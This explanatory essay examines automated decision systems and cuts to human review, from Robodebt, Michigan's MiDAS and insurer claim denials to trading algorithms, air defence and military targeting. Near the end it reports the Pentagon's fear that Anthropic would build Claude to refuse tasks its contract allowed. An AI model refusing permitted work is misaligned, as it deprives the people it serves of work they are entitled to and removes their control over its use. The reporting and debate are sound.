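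The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020, about five years after the pilot, the government settled a class action and, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

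The Robodebt Royal Commission published its findings in 2023 in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Reading from the report, the minister Bill Shorten gave the government's estimated total costs as A$971 million (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). The scheme was planned to raise A$1.7 billion but had a net cost of A$565 million, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

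These figures leave out most of the harm to recipients. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* says people have linked the scheme to a number of suicides. Compensation came to A$112 million, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reports that 54 percent of those paid received less than A$300. In a sealed chapter, the commission also recommended investigating politicians and officials. Canberra Daily reports that the government has published the chapter and that the investigations are complete.

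### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a 30-year-old computer with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency wanted better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs, according to OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports.

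The software had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by August 2015. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The review is better evidence than the outcome of appeals, because staff reopened cases that nobody had contested.

The error rate for all cases was probably lower than 93 percent. In a later review of about 28,000 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed about 47.5 percent of those it examined in the first months of 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An error rate of nearly half is still too high to justify automatic fraud accusations.

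By August 2017 the agency had finished reviewing 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and was refunding $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The article also reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the accusations, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own figure of 47.5 percent. The 85 percent may cover only some of the cases.

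People accused of fraud had trouble appealing. State auditors found that only 8 percent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal, and that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises both audits. In April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Hearings replaced some of the work the agency had saved on first decisions, and a hearing takes much longer than reading a file.

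The agency said its employees would begin double-checking fraud findings in autumn 2015, about two years after the system started. A later audit found that the agency had also made the opposite mistake, setting penalties too low about half the time and possibly missing $840 million, partly because it had not programmed the software correctly, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports.

### The Dutch parents whom officials did look at

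The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid less than their share. It regarded dual nationality as suspicious and stopped allowances without explaining why, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). The authority used a risk score to help choose which applications officials examined.

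Between 2004 and 2019, Dutch parents had to repay all the childcare benefit they had received, sometimes because of very small errors, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). For example, if a mother received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of her own share of the costs, she could owe the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would recover about €200.

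One family had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that their penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and that the authorities took their two daughters into care. It also reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while Dutch News elsewhere gives a figure of over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of the children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

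People took part at every stage. A parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, members of parliament and judges had all played a role, as Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports. In 2024, a second inquiry concluded that the tax authority had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

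Picking risky files for a person to examine worked best in the hypothetical claims office, where the reviewers looked for the software's mistakes. The Dutch officials looked instead for the parents' mistakes, and when they found one, the rule required them to reclaim everything. Adding more officials to do this would have increased the number of ruinous demands.

The government is still paying for the scandal. In June 2026, the Dutch newspaper NRC, citing unnamed sources and internal documents, reported that the Ministry of Finance had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, that would come to €600 million. To tell victims from other parents, officials have to read old files carefully, as the tax authority should have done in the first place, and real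 victims wait longer while they do it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review some medical claims. According to Radiology Business, patients' lawyers allege that Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per request. The lawyers say this let Cigna evade a California law that requires a physician to review each case.

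If the allegation is true, the doctors cannot have deliberated. The denials could still have been right, because a simple check can be enough to show that a plan doesn't cover a procedure. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna calls the lawsuit baseless and says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but even a simple table of rules can replace a doctor's judgment if the doctor signs whatever it produces.

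In March 2025 the judge dismissed several claims. He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Two plaintiffs remain. In August 2026 they and Cigna asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to file their request to represent other patients. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) lists the existing trial date as November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

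### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the US government's health coverage for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had a broken leg and ankle, had about 19 days of rehabilitation before his coverage ended. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. These details come from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

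The newsletter also says that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff would have had almost no discretion, because 1 percent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If managers applied it to an average over hundreds of patients, staff could have approved some long stays, provided shorter ones offset them, but might still have hesitated to do so.

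UnitedHealth says that medical directors, not AI, make its coverage decisions, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, both based on UnitedHealth's contracts with patients. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plan documents had said clinicians would make coverage decisions. For that reason, the court ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about how it used the program.

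In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denied liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and noted that no court had certified the case as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) requires the plaintiffs to name their experts by October 14. The latest filing in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker is another scheduling order, from September 18. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

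### Medicare Advantage refusals in 2026

Government data give a broader picture of these refusals than the lawsuits do. Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve care before they will pay for it. In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. It analyzes 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, where patients receive nursing or therapy after a hospital stay.

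The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. NaviHealth handled half of all requests, and 97 percent of its appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The analysis doesn't separate decisions that software influenced from those it did not, so it can't show that AI caused the denials. It is also about whether patients could enter a facility, while the UnitedHealth lawsuit is largely about how long they could stay.

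Insurers upheld their denials on appeal more often for other kinds of care. MedCity News (2026) reports that they reversed 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. They also initially denied far more of these requests. The three largest insurers denied about 70 to 80 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals.

In 2026, 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members are still in plans that require prior authorization for skilled nursing facilities, and insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post-acute care*. The government has also begun testing AI tools for prior authorization of a limited set of services in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required it.

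### How a low appeal rate hides errors

Institutions often judge their decisions by how many are overturned on appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, 30,000 of them wrongly. If 90% of appeals against wrong refusals succeed and all other appeals fail, the insurer's apparent error rate depends on how many of the wrongly refused people appeal.

| Wrongly refused people who appeal | Refusals reversed | Apparent error rate |
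|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 54 | 0.05% |
| 12% | 3,240 | 3.2% |
| 18% | 4,860 | 4.9% |
| All of them | 27,000 | 27% |

The insurer makes the same number of mistakes in every row, but its measured accuracy improves if less helpful refusal letters reduce the appeal rate from 18 to 12 percent. Michigan's poor notices would have had the same effect, because people who don't learn of an accusation in time cannot contest it.

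The complaints against Cigna and UnitedHealth both put the share of patients who appeal at 0.2 percent, the figure in the table. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the complaint against Cigna alleges that the company uses PxDx partly because it knows how few people will appeal. Cigna replied that the plaintiffs had offered no facts to show an unlawful scheme.

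In the nursing-facility data, insurers denied 120 out of 1,000 requests. Patients appealed about 22 of these denials and won about 21. Insurers could truthfully report that 98 percent of their original decisions stood, while critics could point out that 95 percent of the appealed denials were overturned.

Neither figure is the error rate, which depends on how many unappealed denials were wrong. If every reversed denial was wrong, the rate could be anywhere from 17 percent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99 percent, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true figure below 95 percent. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, or may have no relative to do it for them.

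A reversal doesn't always prove a mistake either. The doctor may have sent in a missing record, or the insurer may have decided that fighting the appeal would cost more than the care. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs accuse the company of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage so that patients never finish the process usually required before a lawsuit, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). If so, the 90 percent reversal rate the plaintiffs cite would overstate how often nH Predict was wrong, because some reversals reflect legal strategy.

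An insurer can estimate what share of its unappealed denials were wrong by having independent clinicians review a random sample. About 400 files would be enough to get within five percentage points. Michigan did something similar when it reopened its fraud cases, but only after years of automated accusations.

### Why the managers' figures looked good

In the claims office, every wrong decision counted as a loss. But an agency that collects a debt from someone who owes nothing gains money from the mistake, at least until someone proves the error. A reviewer who catches the mistake therefore reduces the income in the agency's accounts.

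Suppose an agency raises debts of $2,000 each, and 30 percent of them are false. A careful check costs $100 a case and would stop every false debt. Without the check, the agency saves that $100 and collects an extra $600 per case on average, a gain of $700. If a court later orders it to repay the false debts, it must return the $600. It must also trace the people affected and handle their refunds, which at $500 per false debt adds an average of $150 per case and brings the total to $750. An agency that cares only about its budget will therefore drop the check unless it thinks the chance of having to repay is above 93 percent.

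The example shows why a manager with a savings target may see little reason to keep the check, though it treats the agency as indifferent to the people it harms, which is unfair to many officials. Ministers could announce Robodebt's expected savings when they approved it, years before the refunds, the class action and the inquiry. The report of the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* devotes a chapter to the economic costs, including "the unreality of its projected savings".

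Insurers have a similar incentive. Of their nursing-facility denials, 18 percent are appealed and 95 percent of those are reversed, so insurers avoid paying for the requested stay in 83 percent of the cases they deny. KFF puts the average traditional Medicare payment for such a stay at $16,000. An insurer pays nothing more if the patient pays for the nursing home privately or dies, but it may have to pay for other care, including a return to hospital if the patient goes without treatment.

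Managers could sincerely believe that their systems worked, because the people who knew otherwise were scattered, poor or ill, and the cost of each mistake did not come out of the department's budget. These cases therefore don't prove that managers wanted false debts or wrongful denials.

### Would a person have made the same mistake?

Some of this harm came from bad rules rather than from the lack of human staff. We can tell the two apart by asking whether a careful official applying the same rule as the software would have reached the same wrong result. If so, bringing officials back to apply the rule will not help, and the institution has to change it.

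Careful officials applied the Dutch repayment rule, and parents still lost their homes. The risk score partly determined which parents came under suspicion, but even a perfectly fair score would have led to the same penalty for different parents. The main remedy was a proportionate rule, along with officials and judges willing to depart from a harsh one.

In Australia, a clerk who averaged a yearly income over 26 fortnights would have calculated the same false debt as the software, and the method would have been just as unlawful. But a clerk could also have asked for payslips, and working by hand limited the number of mistakes. At 20,000 files a year, clerks would have needed decades to process as many files as the software did in three or four years. Removing them let the unlawful method reach hundreds of thousands of recipients before courts and journalists had much time to react.

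The strongest evidence that removing people can itself cause errors comes from Michigan. When staff re-examined 22,427 cases under the agency's fraud rules, they rejected the fraud accusation in 93 percent of them. The staff knew by then that the system was being criticized, which may have made them more lenient, but leniency alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Many of the accusations would probably never have gone out if someone had read the files first.

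The insurers' cases don't settle whether more human review would have changed the decisions. A Cigna doctor who spent five minutes on each claim might have signed most of the same denials. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs say employees had to follow a prediction. If that is accurate, hiring more employees would change little unless they were allowed to disagree with the prediction.

### Where cutting human judgment did less harm

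Public bodies have also reduced human judgment without comparable damage. The Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, cut radiologists' readings by 44 percent while finding more cancers. Screening differs from paying benefits, and a radiologist still looked at every scan. But the trial shows that an institution can remove much routine work if it tests the change before adopting it and can count the errors that nobody complains about.

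A benefit agency or insurer could also let software approve requests but never refuse them. Insurers approved 88 percent of nursing-facility requests in June 2024. If software had approved those and sent the rest to clinicians who had to read the file, patients in the simple cases could have had an immediate answer, and the clinicians would have had about one request in eight to examine. The clinicians would still need enough time for each file and the freedom to approve the request.

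Automatic approvals also produce errors. If the auditors and NRC are right, Michigan's uncollected penalties and the Dutch government's compensation to the wrong parents both ran to hundreds of millions. The institution that made the decision bears those losses, so it has a reason to look for them, and it can find them by auditing its own payments. Such an audit would miss a patient who gave up after a wrongful refusal, because no payment was made.

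## What happens when rivals decide faster than people can think?

Australia's welfare agency could have spent another month on each Robodebt file without losing anything to a competitor. A trading firm or an air-defence crew has less freedom to wait, because a rival is acting in the meantime. In such cases the loss from delay, *d* in the rule for reviewing a single case, matters much more than the reviewer's wages, and it depends on how fast the rival decides.

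### A game in which both sides drop approval

In a hypothetical example, two hostile navies have ships with automated guns, and each navy must decide whether a person has to approve every shot. If both keep approval, each scores zero. If only one drops it, that navy gains 6 points from shooting sooner and its rival loses 6. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage from speed. A navy without approval also expects to lose 2 points through mistakes that a person would have caught, such as firing on its own helicopter.

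| Payoffs (A, B) | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| A drops approval | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps approval, A scores 4 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A scores −2 by dropping it too and −6 by keeping it. A therefore does better without approval whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The only equilibrium is for both to drop approval, because neither side can then do better by changing only its own choice. Both would score higher if both kept it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

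Suppose a side gains *s* if only it is fast, loses *t* if only its rival is fast, and expects to lose *c* from its own mistakes if it acts without human approval. It does better to drop approval against a slow rival if *s* is greater than *c*, and against a fast rival if *t* is greater than *c*.

| Situation | *s* | *t* | *c* | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 6 | 6 | 2 | Both drop approval |
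| Mistakes are costly to the side that makes them | 6 | 6 | 8 | Both keep it |
| Speed brings little advantage | 1 | 1 | 2 | Both keep it |
| Speed gains little, but slowness is dangerous | 1 | 6 | 2 | Both keep it, or both drop it |

In the last row, neither navy wants to drop approval first, but each would follow if the other did. Suspicion is then enough to start a race that neither wants. If each navy could check whether the other still required approval, neither would have a reason to start one.

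Harm to others does not restrain either navy. Suppose each navy's mistakes also take 5 points from its rival. If both drop approval, each scores −7, but if only one goes back to approval, it scores −11. Each would keep approval only if all the harm it caused counted against its own score, which would raise *c* from 2 to 7.

Rivals who face each other for years can threaten to drop human approval as soon as they catch the other side doing so. With the original payoffs, a navy that cheats for one year gains 4 points, then loses them over two years in which neither side requires approval. If the cheating stays hidden for three years, the navy gains 12 points, which take six such years to cancel. Cheating is fairly easy to hide, because approval may be only a software setting and an observer who sees a gun fire can't tell whether anyone approved the shot.

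### The race to trade first

Trading firms have competed on speed for decades. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces this competition to the way exchanges process orders. Most exchanges handle orders continuously and one at a time, so the order that arrives first trades first, even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead.

Suppose a firm offers to sell shares in an index fund in New York at $100.00. The price of a futures contract on the same index jumps in Chicago, so each share is now worth $100.05. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals rush to accept it. The exchange processes the ten messages one by one, so the firm has one chance in ten of cancelling in time. It usually loses five cents a share, although everyone saw the public news at the same moment. To cover such losses, it has to offer ordinary investors worse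 prices.

Using exchange data precise to the millisecond, Budish and colleagues showed that prices which move together over human timescales stop doing so over very short ones, creating chances for profit. Between 2005 and 2011, as firms competed to trade faster, the typical chance to profit from a gap between the Chicago futures and the New York fund went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, but the profit from each stayed about the same. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that a private company spent $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that opened in 2010. The cable cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13.

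Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. Under continuous trading, a firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals wins every race. With tenth-of-a-second batches, its speed helps only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand. Otherwise all the orders reach the same auction and the best price wins.

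In the game, batches shrink *s* and *t*. They don't return the decision to a person, because nobody can consider a trade in a tenth of a second, or even in the full second suggested in the 2013 draft. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also predicted from theory that batches would make small, sudden crashes less likely, because more orders would be available at each auction. Exchanges that earn money by selling fast connections have little reason to test this prediction.

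### A sale with no minimum price

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly, an event traders call the Flash Crash. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* reports that at 2:32 p.m. the investment firm Waddell & Reed scheduled the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm could have arranged one large private trade or managed the sale manually. Instead, it used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

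Trading volume was a poor sign of how much the market could absorb. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. High-speed firms buy them but don't want to keep them, so they trade them back and forth until the volume reaches 200,000. The algorithm then sells 18,000, although no new buyer has appeared. Something like this happened that day. The CFTC and SEC's joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes 14 seconds in which high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

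Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, stressed in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and buyers were already scarce. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders in the same market, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Still, whoever set up the big sale had time to think before it began, and could have set a minimum price that would have made the algorithm stop selling as the market fell.

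### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, left its order system unable to recognise when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders, roughly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

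People at Knight had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent employees 97 emails that identified an error. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. After trading began, Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began sending unwanted orders too. Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the tool could not stop orders when the firm exceeded its own financial limits.

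In the game, a firm has a reason to keep human approval if the cost of its own mistakes, *c*, is high. Knight bore most of the cost of its error, and the loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports. Despite this risk, it had no automatic stop. A high *c* restrains a firm only if the firm expects that cost.

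### Limits that act at machine speed

Nobody could have approved 1,500 orders a second, but people can set pre-trade risk limits. Before the day starts, they decide how much the firm may order or risk losing, and software blocks any order that would exceed the limit. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have such controls. According to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*, the rule is meant to protect other traders and the stability of the financial system as well as the broker. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under it.

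If Knight's losses had built up evenly, a limit that stopped its trading after one minute would have reduced them from $460 million to about $10 million. The case for such limits relies mostly on hypothetical calculations like this one, because a crash that a limit prevents leaves little to study. Knight's case also shows that a rule requiring limits won't help if a firm fails to connect them to its orders.

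A circuit breaker pauses trading in one security or the whole market after a large price move. People set the threshold in advance, and the pause gives them time to think. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. According to the CFTC and SEC, selling pressure eased during the halt and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for much human thought, but it was long enough to interrupt algorithms that were responding to one another. Prices might have recovered anyway, so this one episode at most suggests that the halt helped.

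Later pauses have had mixed results. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, a 7 percent fall triggered a 15-minute pause on four days, and prices never fell far enough afterward to close the market. But on August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual securities more than a thousand times, which made index funds harder to price because traders couldn't tell what the shares inside them were worth. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it closed the market early twice. One possible reason for those closures is what economists call the magnet effect, in which people who expect a halt hurry to sell before it starts, and their selling brings the halt closer.

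Limits and circuit breakers reduce the damage from mistakes without slowing the side that uses them. In the game, this makes dropping approval more attractive but the result less harmful. If limits cut *c* from 2 to 0.5, both sides still drop approval, but each loses 0.5 instead of 2.

### A minute to identify an aircraft

Suppose a missile travels a kilometre a second and radar detects it 60 kilometres away. The defenders have a minute before it arrives. If they need 10 seconds to launch an interceptor and want 20 in reserve for a second attempt, a person has 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. If ten missiles arrive together, that leaves three seconds for each.

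The Patriot, an American air-defence system, was built for this kind of attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of an American F/A-18 in April. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

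So a person took part in the decision, but their information came from the system that had made the mistake. The inquiry also found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threats in Iraq, that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms, and that the battery lacked some of its communications links. The Tornado's equipment for identifying it as friendly had probably failed. If the battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

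In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own inquiry, describing Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on just one mission in a thousand, it would raise about 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would usually be wrong. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, and better identification of friendly aircraft.

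The radar, the missile and the minute available for a decision were much the same as in the war the designers had planned for. But in the weeks before the invasion, the planners could have adjusted the criteria, training and degree of automation for a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly jets.

### Target lists and the 20-second review

Choosing whom to attack is a different problem from stopping an incoming missile. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, says militaries have shortened "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, from hours to minutes or seconds. Software can also produce many more targets than people could find unaided. Even if a person decides on each one, they may have very little time to do so.

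The best-known claims about review times concern Gaza. Israel's military has openly described using software that helps suggest targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army's check of a sample had found errors in about 10 percent of cases.

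The military disputed this account. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders have not had the records to establish how long reviews usually took. The officers' accounts are detailed and similar, but they are anonymous, and practice may have varied between units.

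If the reported figures are right, the need for speed alone doesn't explain why analysts spent only 20 seconds on each name. Reviewing 37,000 names at that pace takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or 46 eight-hour days for a hundred analysts. That is a lot of time for an army at war, but no incoming missile forced analysts to check a name within seconds. The decision to strike can be urgent because a suspect may stay in one place only briefly, but analysts can usually check whether he is the right man before anyone has located him. At a 10 percent error rate, the list would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

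Faster software could also give people more information to consider. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public maps will flag anomalies for a person to review. The report also describes a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon is investigating the strike, and the report does not attribute it to AI. An automatic check for nearby schools would take almost no time, but it would help only if a flag led someone to hold the strike and review the target.

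### What US policy requires

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, requires reviews of autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a June 2026 NDTV report. That phrase could cover a human on the loop, or a commander's judgment when switching a weapon on. Campaigners want a stricter standard of "meaningful human control", and the UN Secretary-General wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

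*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, makes commanders responsible for meeting legal obligations, and requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which fits a human on the loop better than one who approves each action.

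The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. The document, which Bloomberg obtained, describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That account of current practice doesn't contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future.

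Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument about speed on September 30, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to provide drones and other autonomous systems across the US military. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

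The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic is partly about who may decide how much human control a weapon needs. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using its Claude models in autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage.

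Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The government argued in court that the company's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude, and might disable systems during operations. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports both arguments. The June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government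 use of their products.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless" and held that the government had punished a critic. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

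Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, warning that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

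Neither case will decide whether autonomous weapons are a good idea. In the game's terms, Anthropic's claim is about *c*, the cost of mistakes with today's models, while the Pentagon's doctrine concerns *t*, the cost of being slower than an enemy. Both could be high. Comparing them would require realistic tests of how often these weapons choose the wrong target and how much a person's approval would delay them. The government also argues that elected officials and military commanders should make this choice rather than a supplier, which no test could settle. One can accept that argument and still agree with Amodei about the weapons.

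### When is there really no time?

People can't deliberate about a single case when the facts arrive too late to consider before acting and waiting would do more harm than a likely mistake. Some missile defence meets both conditions. A crew with 30 seconds can sometimes notice that something is wrong, but it can't investigate. High-frequency trading meets them only because exchanges reward whoever arrives first, and a different auction design could change that. The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza don't meet them, because more analysts or a shorter list would have allowed more time to review each person listed.

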